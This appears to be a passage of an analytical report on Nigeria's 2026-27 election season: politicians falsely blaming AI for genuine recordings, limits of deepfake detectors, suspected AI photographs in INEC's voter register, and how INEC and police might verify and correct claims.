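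Atiku's denial was therefore probably honest, but it may not have helped him much. Ajakaiye believed the recording strengthened an existing suspicion that politicians rig elections. It is also still remembered as an AI fake. For example, Techpoint Africa's *How AI could disrupt Nigeria’s 2027 election* repeats TheCable's word "deepfake" without mentioning the splicing.

### Senator Oshiomhole on a private jet

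In early February 2026, a grainy video of about 30 seconds appeared to show Adams Oshiomhole massaging a woman's feet on a private jet. Oshiomhole is the senator for Edo North and a former national chairman of the APC. The video looked especially bad because he had recently drawn criticism for saying on television that food was becoming too cheap.

His media office called it a "poorly crafted and edited fake AI video" and blamed "malicious actors", according to PRNigeria's *Fact Check*. Blaming opponents was the only kind of denial that worked against video in the American experiments, and this statement resembles it. One Facebook user who believed the statement called the video "a handiwork of opposition elements".

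DUBAWA's *Oshiomole lied, viral video not AI-generated* (2026) traced the video to the TikTok account of Leshaan Da Gama, a South African influencer and adult content creator, who had already deleted it. DUBAWA's checkers saw consistent lighting and none of the usual blurring around fingers and reflections. The detector Attestiv found almost no sign of a replaced face or generated images, although it had found plenty in an earlier fake DUBAWA used for comparison. Tencent's detector was inconclusive, and Deepware could not analyse the file.

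DUBAWA rated the senator's claim "false", but concluded more cautiously that there was "insufficient evidence" that AI made the video and that it was "likely real". A checker can fail to find AI in a video because there is none or because the tools missed it. Good generators no longer blur fingers, so clear fingers don't show that a video is real.

Da Gama's own account is better evidence than the detectors. Other news outlets reported that she wrote on Instagram, "Video wasn't AI but okay, believe your senator." Her word doesn't prove the video is real, because she didn't reply to DUBAWA's message and influencers can benefit from scandals. But if she or someone else on the plane recorded the video, the original file may still exist, and an independent examiner could check it.

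Two other fact-checks also disputed the senator's claim. PRNigeria rated it "misleading", according to Economic Confidential's *PRNigeria Fact-Check*, and The Whistler's *FACT-CHECK* found that the video was not AI-generated.

However, a programme on the Edo Broadcasting Service, the state's own broadcaster, flagged the video as a deepfake after using AI-assisted tools and examining single frames, according to Gatekeepers News' *EBS Morning Drive Flags Viral Oshiomhole Jet Video With Lady As Deepfake*. The file it examined, VID-20260204-WA0013.mp4, is named the way WhatsApp names files people receive, so the programme was probably working from a compressed copy, and compression can cause real footage to be flagged as fake. Oshiomhole is also a former governor of the state, so viewers have a reason to want a second opinion.

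The video is probably genuine. After it circulated, the senator's office blamed AI, but most of the fact-checkers disagreed. Nobody has publicly confirmed the man's identity from an original file, and a Premium Times report on allAfrica describes only "a man resembling" the senator. Culture Custodian nevertheless presents the case as a settled example of a politician falsely blaming AI.

### The senator's speech in Ilesa

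As an example, Babatunde told Deutsche Welle about a lawmaker who had recently made inflammatory remarks at a campaign rally and then said the clips were manipulated. The article does not name the lawmaker. The best match is Francis Fadahunsi, the APC senator for Osun East, but nobody has confirmed that Babatunde meant him. Fadahunsi's remarks also date from August 2026, more than three months before the article.

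Fadahunsi was reportedly speaking to APC supporters in Ilesa a few days before Osun's governorship election on 15 August. A video less than two minutes long seemed to show him urging them to kill members of Accord, the party of Governor Ademola Adeleke. Adeleke's campaign asked Inspector-General Disu to investigate, according to NigerianEye's *Adeleke Campaign Urges Police to Probe Fadahunsi’s ‘Inciting’ Remarks* (2026).

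In a statement printed in THISDAY's *Fadahunsi* (2026), the senator said that the singer Davido, who is the governor's nephew, and Pelumi Olajengbesi had circulated a clip "deliberately edited" from a speech of about 24 minutes. He did not blame AI. He said he had told his audience that the APC would retaliate if Accord's "thugs" did not stop killing APC members. He added that his party would defend its people even on election day.

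He gave a different explanation on Channels Television. *Osun poll* (Agbo, 2026) quotes him as saying that he had told supporters to "kill them by their votes", a metaphor for winning. In his first defence, he conceded that he was talking about real violence, although a long speech could contain both a threat to retaliate and a metaphor about voting.

Police summoned Osun's APC senator over comments they called threatening, inciting and intimidating (Abdulrasheed, 2026, *Police invite Osun's APC senator over viral threat*). The lawyer Inibehe Effiong objected that releasing him after questioning would amount to an "official endorsement of anarchy" (Simon, 2026, *Osun Election*).

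No independent fact-check of the clip seems to have been published. The senator confirmed in a statement that he gave the speech and that he warned of retaliation. The allegation that he unconditionally told the crowd to kill Accord members is unproven, as is his claim that the editing changed his meaning.

Even a perfect deepfake detector would be useless here, because a two-minute clip cut from a genuine speech is still genuine. The detector would correctly report "no AI", and both sides could quote that result. Anyone with the full 24 minutes could settle most of the argument by listening to what came before and after the disputed words. Whichever side the full speech supported, Fadahunsi or his rivals, had the strongest reason to publish it.

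### What the police would have to show

The most recent of these claims came on 28 November, when Ibrahim Kabir Masari, President Tinubu's Special Adviser on Political Matters, said that AI had fabricated viral videos of crowds chanting against the president, according to NigerianEye's *Masari Dismisses Anti-Tinubu Chants as AI-Generated, Defends Islamic Clerics* (2026). He could be right about some or all of them, since fake crowds have circulated before. If he is wrong, police would have to contradict a presidential adviser seven weeks before the president stands for re-election.

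The coverage of the Atiku, Oshiomhole and Fadahunsi cases does not mention any police finding that a disputed recording was genuine. Police may have published one in another case, but if so it is not well known. They have, however, announced that recordings were false. On 29 June 2026, the Abuja command said that someone had created a false political story by altering a video of Peter Obi addressing police officers, Vanguard reported. The command traced the footage to 2024, when officers went to the Labour Party's headquarters during a leadership dispute. In Isan-Ekiti, the police commissioner confirmed that the unrest in a viral video had happened, but the argument there was about its cause.

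If police announce only the recordings they find to be fake, people will learn little from their silence about the others. The police could be protecting a politician, or they might not have examined a recording at all.

It is harder to prove that a recording is real than that it is fake, because one impossible detail can show that a video is fake, but no single feature proves that it is genuine. A detection tool finding no signs of AI is not enough either. For a leaked private conversation, investigators may have no original file, second recording or reliable witness, and the accurate finding would then be "undetermined".

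The software would also do more damage by flagging a genuine recording as fake than by missing a deepfake. If it flags a genuine recording of a politician taking a bribe, he gets an official document to use against his critics, and the person who exposed him may become a suspect.

People who distrust the police will not accept a verdict that a recording is real or fake without evidence, and some have good reason. CJID has accused officers of the police cybercrime centre of torturing a journalist, so it can hardly be expected to take the centre's word about a recording that embarrasses the government.

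The police could let others check their findings by publishing the evidence along with the verdict. For a spliced recording, they would link to the original speeches and give the time at which each phrase occurs. For a detector result, they would give the software's name and version, the score, the threshold and the scores of comparable genuine recordings, as Dubawa did for the Tinubu audio. They could also publish the file's hash, a short code calculated from its contents, so that outsiders can confirm they are testing an identical copy. A version forwarded through WhatsApp would usually have a different hash, because the app compresses it again.

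Some recordings are too private or dangerous to publish. For these, the police could give the earliest copy to two outside examiners, one chosen by the politician and one by whoever released the recording, and publish both reports. This would take days, and the Atiku recording appeared less than a day before voting began. If another recording appears that late, on 15 January, it may be most useful for police to say before the polls open what they have checked and what they still do not know.

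## Suspect photographs in the voter register and INEC's AI Division

In late October 2026, INEC had to assess photographs in its voter register after Nigerians found some that looked AI-generated. The dispute lasted through November. INEC prefers to answer doubts about its work with public statements.

### Who found the photographs

INEC displayed a preliminary register in the country's wards from 9 to 15 October and put it on its website on 26 October. People posted screenshots on X within hours, according to NigerianEye's *INEC faces backlash over ‘AI-generated photos, names of deceased persons’* (2026). One user, Decosule, asked why there were AI images at polling units in Ward 11 of Etsako West, in Edo State. Deutsche Welle lists exaggerated facial features among the signs people noticed.

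Other users said they had found the names of dead relatives on the list. One described a second record with the same name, date of birth and national identity number as their own, but a different photograph, gender and local government area. An INEC official allegedly called this a coincidence, but each identity number should belong to only one person.

Some posts went much further, and one claimed without evidence that INEC had created the fake voters to help President Tinubu. Another claim, that the register contained millions of duplicates, had some basis. On 1 December INEC's chairman, Joash Amupitan, said that about 2.4 million names in the older part of the register were double or triple registrations, Vanguard reported, but he did not say that anyone had voted with them.

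Nobody has published a reliable count of the AI photographs. The screenshots that NigerianEye describes came from one part of Edo. The figure in the headline of Innocent's *INEC flags 268 voter records over suspected AI-generated photos* (2 November 2026) may be missing three zeros, because a week later INEC said it had reviewed 268,000 disputed records of all kinds. Leadership reports that Mohammed Kudu Haruna, an INEC commissioner, said only that there had been "a lot of" AI-generated photographs and that INEC had taken them down.

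### What INEC's investigation found

INEC replied on 27 October, a day after it published the register. It said the register was not final and that it had already flagged questionable records during the display in the wards. On 30 October Lawrence Bayode, its technology director, said some of INEC's own registration officers had used their logins to add irregular records. He said INEC knew what the officers did and how, but added, "honestly, I don't know why" (Agbo, 2026, *INEC ICT director reveals how AI-generated photos entered voter register*).

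The motive matters because an officer who invents people to meet a daily target could leave records very similar to those of an officer who works for a politician.

Amupitan gave the main findings on the August 2025 to July 2026 registration drive on 9 November. THISDAY's *INEC Removes 1.6m Invalid Registrations From Voters Register* (2026) gives the fullest account.

| Stage | Records |
|---|---|
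| Collected in the 2025/2026 drive | 11,088,238 |
| Flagged by INEC's matching software | 1,545,052 |
| Confirmed invalid before the preliminary register came out | 1,277,052 |
| Reviewed after the display | 268,000 |
| – of these, invalid | 217,722 |
| – of these, valid and kept | 50,278 |
| Found invalid in extra screening | 113,886 |
| Total invalid | 1,608,660 |

INEC also removed 873 records of people it had confirmed were dead.

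Almost 80% of the 1.6 million records that news reports described as purged never appeared in the published register. INEC removed 331,608 after the display. The 268,000 reviewed records exactly match the number that the software had flagged and INEC had not yet ruled on, which suggests that INEC mistakenly published them as ordinary voters. Four out of five of those records turned out to be invalid. INEC has not discussed this apparent mistake.

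None of these numbers is a count of AI photographs. AFP's *Nigeria purges 1.6 million names from voter register* (2026) points out that INEC did not specify whether or how AI was involved in the purged records. Many of those records probably involved no wrongdoing. Amupitan said that most complaints about missing names came from people who had moved and registered again instead of transferring their registration. The software cancelled the second registration, so their names are still listed under their old address.

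INEC blames 54 people in ten states for deliberately bypassing its procedures. Premium Times reported that they are 19 permanent employees and 35 temporary staff, and that INEC has passed their details to law enforcement agencies. If they had created all the invalid records, each would have made almost 30,000 on average, which is another reason to think that most of the records have a more ordinary explanation. INEC has not publicly named the 54 or said how many records each added, and there is no sign yet of any charges.

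### Synthetic faces and bad photographs

Bayode said that some of the strange pictures were AI-generated and others were just "very bad registration". Haruna also raised the possibility that real voters had digitally altered their own photographs before uploading them.

Software that detects traces of AI cannot resolve these cases, because INEC must determine whether the registered person exists and is the one in the photograph.

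| Photograph | Is there a real voter? | Likely detector result | Better check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face made entirely by AI | Probably not | AI | Ask the person to appear |
| Blurred or badly lit photograph | Probably | Unreliable | Take a new photograph |
| Real face changed by a filter | Yes | Possibly AI | Compare with the photograph in the national identity database |
| Photograph of somebody else | Perhaps | Not AI | Search the register for the same face |

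The age of a record is another clue to whether its photograph is AI-generated. According to Amupitan, most of the duplicates and strange pictures on social media came from records made between 2011 and 2023. Convincing AI faces became easy to obtain only around 2019, so a photograph that an officer took in 2011 cannot be one, however odd it looks. Someone could have replaced the original later, though, and INEC listed "substituted photographs" among the problems it examined. INEC could settle this by publishing the date each suspect picture entered the database.

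### How voters enrol and prove who they are

To enrol a voter, a registration officer logs in to a machine, enters the person's details, scans their fingerprints and photographs their face. INEC then runs the records through its Automated Biometric Identification System (ABIS), which looks for the same person under two entries. After that it displays the register so that the public can object, and prints a voter card for each valid record.

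On election day, voters must go to the polling unit where they are registered. An official there uses a device called the Bimodal Voter Accreditation System (BVAS) to compare each voter's fingerprint or face with the stored record. Voters receive a ballot paper only if one of the two matches.

Deutsche Welle reports that poor mobile signals delayed these checks in 2023. INEC (2026) also blames extreme heat and bad storage for faults in the devices, in its account of a talk Amupitan gave in London on 12 November.

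### What a fake photograph could do

Nobody can pass the device's face check as a voter with an AI-generated photograph, because no real person has that face. The invented voter could still pass the fingerprint check if the officer had scanned a real accomplice's fingers. But an accomplice who wanted several votes would need his prints on several records, and ABIS is designed to detect such duplicates.

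This may explain INEC's finding that some officers misused rules meant for unusual cases, including people with disabilities. INEC has not said which rules, but the obvious one would let an officer register someone who cannot give fingerprints. A record without fingerprints would be harder for ABIS to match. It would also leave the face as the only check on polling day, which a voter would fail if the photograph on the record were AI-generated.

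Anyone who wanted a fraudulent registration they could vote with would do better to use a real accomplice's photograph, perhaps altered just enough to avoid the search for duplicates while still matching the accomplice at the polling unit. Such a photograph wouldn't need to look strange, so the exaggerated faces people shared on X may be among the less dangerous entries.

Swapping the photograph on a genuine voter's record could do more harm. A stranger could then pass the face check and vote in that person's name. The real voter could still pass the fingerprint check, but might arrive to find the vote already used.

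One X user claimed that a polling unit with 2,000 voters could record 10,000 votes using duplicates and AI. That would not work if officials used the devices properly, because every vote needs a person who has passed the check. Amupitan also says INEC's system will now keep any result with too many votes off the online results portal. Fake names would be more useful to corrupt officials who bypassed the device, since a longer register makes a large false total more believable. INEC is keeping the paper results form as a fallback where electronic transmission fails, so outsiders would need to compare those forms with the number of voters the device had checked.

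Amupitan said in London that INEC's review of the 2023 elections had traced the worst problems mainly to collation centres, where officials add up results from the polling units. Changing the totals there does not require fake photographs in the register.

The clean-up risks removing genuine voters. INEC kept 50,278 records that the software had flagged, and each presumably belonged to a person who could have lost the right to vote. A genuine voter with worn fingertips could also have trouble on polling day if their photograph is blurred or heavily filtered, because both the fingerprint and face checks might fail.

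### The AI Division

INEC's AI Division is part of its technology department, which Bayode runs. Oyeyemi reported its creation on 6 October, three weeks before the dispute over the register. Premium Times presented it as news on 25 November, after Amupitan's spokesman described it at a conference in Abuja, so some readers may have mistaken it for a response to the photographs.

The AI Division's stated job is to deal with misinformation and manipulated media, such as deepfakes, cloned voices and fabricated videos. INEC has not said publicly how many people work there, what software they use or how well it performs, so outsiders know as little about its tools as about those of the police. INEC's AI policy was also unfinished in mid-November, though Haruna said INEC would share it with the media soon.

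INEC says it is working more closely with news organisations, fact-checkers and civil society groups to get correct information to the public quickly. It deals with the police through an existing committee on election security, which covers threats before, during and after the vote. No published procedure sets out when the division would pass a fake to the police or who would ask a platform to remove it.

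Because the division is in the technology department, its staff work beside the people who run the voter database and can quickly check claims about it. But that department also manages the system that let officers add false records, so it would be judging its own work in any new dispute about the register.

### The five-point approach

In September 2026, in a speech that a fellow commissioner read for him, Amupitan set out five things INEC should do. Arise News and News Central TV give the same list:

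- plan technology and public communication together
- answer false claims within the same news cycle
- tell the public about known weaknesses and safeguards in advance
- work more closely with media scholars, fact-checkers and platforms
- keep investing in media literacy

He added that INEC would respond with better and faster information and would not restrict journalism or dissent.

INEC had a chance to follow this advice a few weeks later, during the register dispute. It responded fairly quickly, with a first reply in about a day and an explanation of the cause within four days. But it did badly at warning people in advance. INEC says it knew about questionable records before it put the register online, but there is no sign that it told readers to expect them. A paragraph at the top of the web page saying that 268,000 records were still under review would have made the accusations of a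 cover-up much harder to believe.

### The technology audit and the mock election

The same speech mentioned an audit of INEC's election technology, which was to cover backup systems, disaster recovery and penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into a system to find its weak points. INEC does not appear to have published any results. It would be sensible to keep some details secret before an election, but INEC could at least say who did the tests and whether they checked registration officers' logins.

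The mock election took place on 28 November in 17,676 polling units, about a tenth of the total. *INEC’s mock poll reveals strength, gaps* (Itua, 2026) reports that the devices and the results portal largely worked, but that turnout was poor in most states. By 10 a.m. nobody had come to one unit in Kano with 2,148 registered voters. Eight of 736 voters had come to another unit there, and four of 546 to a third. Officials were absent for hours in Kaduna, materials came late in Enugu and Imo, and some voters in Nasarawa and Bayelsa could not find their names. *Low turnout, BVAS glitches mar INEC mock accreditation in Ondo* (Ayobami, 2026) also reports faults in the devices.

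Amupitan called the exercise "very impressive" and suggested that a monthly clean-up day had kept people at home. But checking eight people is not much of a test for a device. INEC has cut the maximum number of voters per device from 1,250 to 850, and expects each check to take one or two minutes. At the 2023 turnout of 26.7%, a device with 850 voters would check about 227 of them, which would take about four to eight hours. If all 850 came, the checks would take at least 14 hours.

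The reports of the exercise do not mention any rehearsal of a response to false information. INEC could have released a harmless test message, such as a made-up change of address for one polling unit, and measured how long its correction took to reach voters there.

### Correction and arrest

The approaches of INEC and the police differ most in speed. INEC can correct a false message about where or when to vote as soon as it sees one, whereas police took eight days to arrest a suspect over the fake Tinubu recording.

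INEC's mistakes also do less harm than police mistakes. If INEC wrongly calls a message false, it can apologise and correct the statement, but someone the police wrongly arrest may spend weeks in a cell.

INEC sets the election dates, assigns the polling units, approves the list of candidates and declares the results, so it has the best information on the subjects where a lie could stop someone voting. *INEC urges media to amplify truth as AI misinformation mounts* (Suleiman, 2026) reports Amupitan's warning that people routinely use AI tools to confuse voters about procedures. INEC will also have 707,384 temporary staff on each election day, who could repeat a correction aloud, in the local language, to people who never saw it online.

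INEC has no special knowledge outside those subjects, so it can't say whether a senator is the man in a video or whether a leaked call is real.

Corrections also don't punish or deter anyone, so police are sometimes necessary, as in the register case. INEC could delete the false records itself, but police may need bank records, seized phones and interviews under caution to find out whether anyone paid the 54 officials. Investigating this would be a better use of police time than most arrests over social media posts, because the suspects allegedly used official logins to falsify the voter register, and INEC should have a log of what each of them did.

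INEC has also gone to the police over a personal allegation against its chairman, Amupitan. Social media users linked his phone number to a controversial X account, which raised doubts about his neutrality. He says that he has never had an X account, that an independent forensic review was carried out, and that the matter was sent to the Inspector-General and the Department of State Services, the domestic intelligence agency. In its description of the case, INEC does not name the reviewer or give the findings. Publishing the review would fit the promise of better information more closely than asking the security services to investigate.

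### Whether people would believe INEC

Many Nigerians do not trust INEC, which is the main objection to relying on it. Amupitan admitted in London that the 2023 elections had left "a significant trust deficit" from which the commission had not fully recovered. Chibuike Mgbeahuruike, an election consultant at the Centre for Democracy and Development, told Deutsche Welle that AI material in INEC's own systems could weaken confidence further.

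The objection is strongest when INEC itself is accused. Someone who believes that INEC invented voters for the president can take its removal of 1.6 million records as evidence of this, and would have taken a refusal to remove them the same way. The objection matters less for a false message about a polling unit, because voters can check INEC's correction by visiting the unit, asking a neighbour, or consulting fact-checkers and local radio stations.

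Publishing the register damaged INEC's reputation in the short term, but the resulting complaints about old records led INEC to approve a second clean-up on 9 November. That clean-up found the 2.4 million invalid entries. Bayode credits the matching software with exposing the false registrations, but many of the older duplicates had been on the list for years before the public started looking.

INEC plans to publish the final register on 15 December, a month before the presidential vote. It could add the number of records removed in each state and the reason for each removal, with a separate count for AI photographs. It could also let an observer group check the register without relying on INEC or a detector, by choosing 300 names at random and trying to find the people. If all 300 were real, the share of invented voters would very probably be below 1%.
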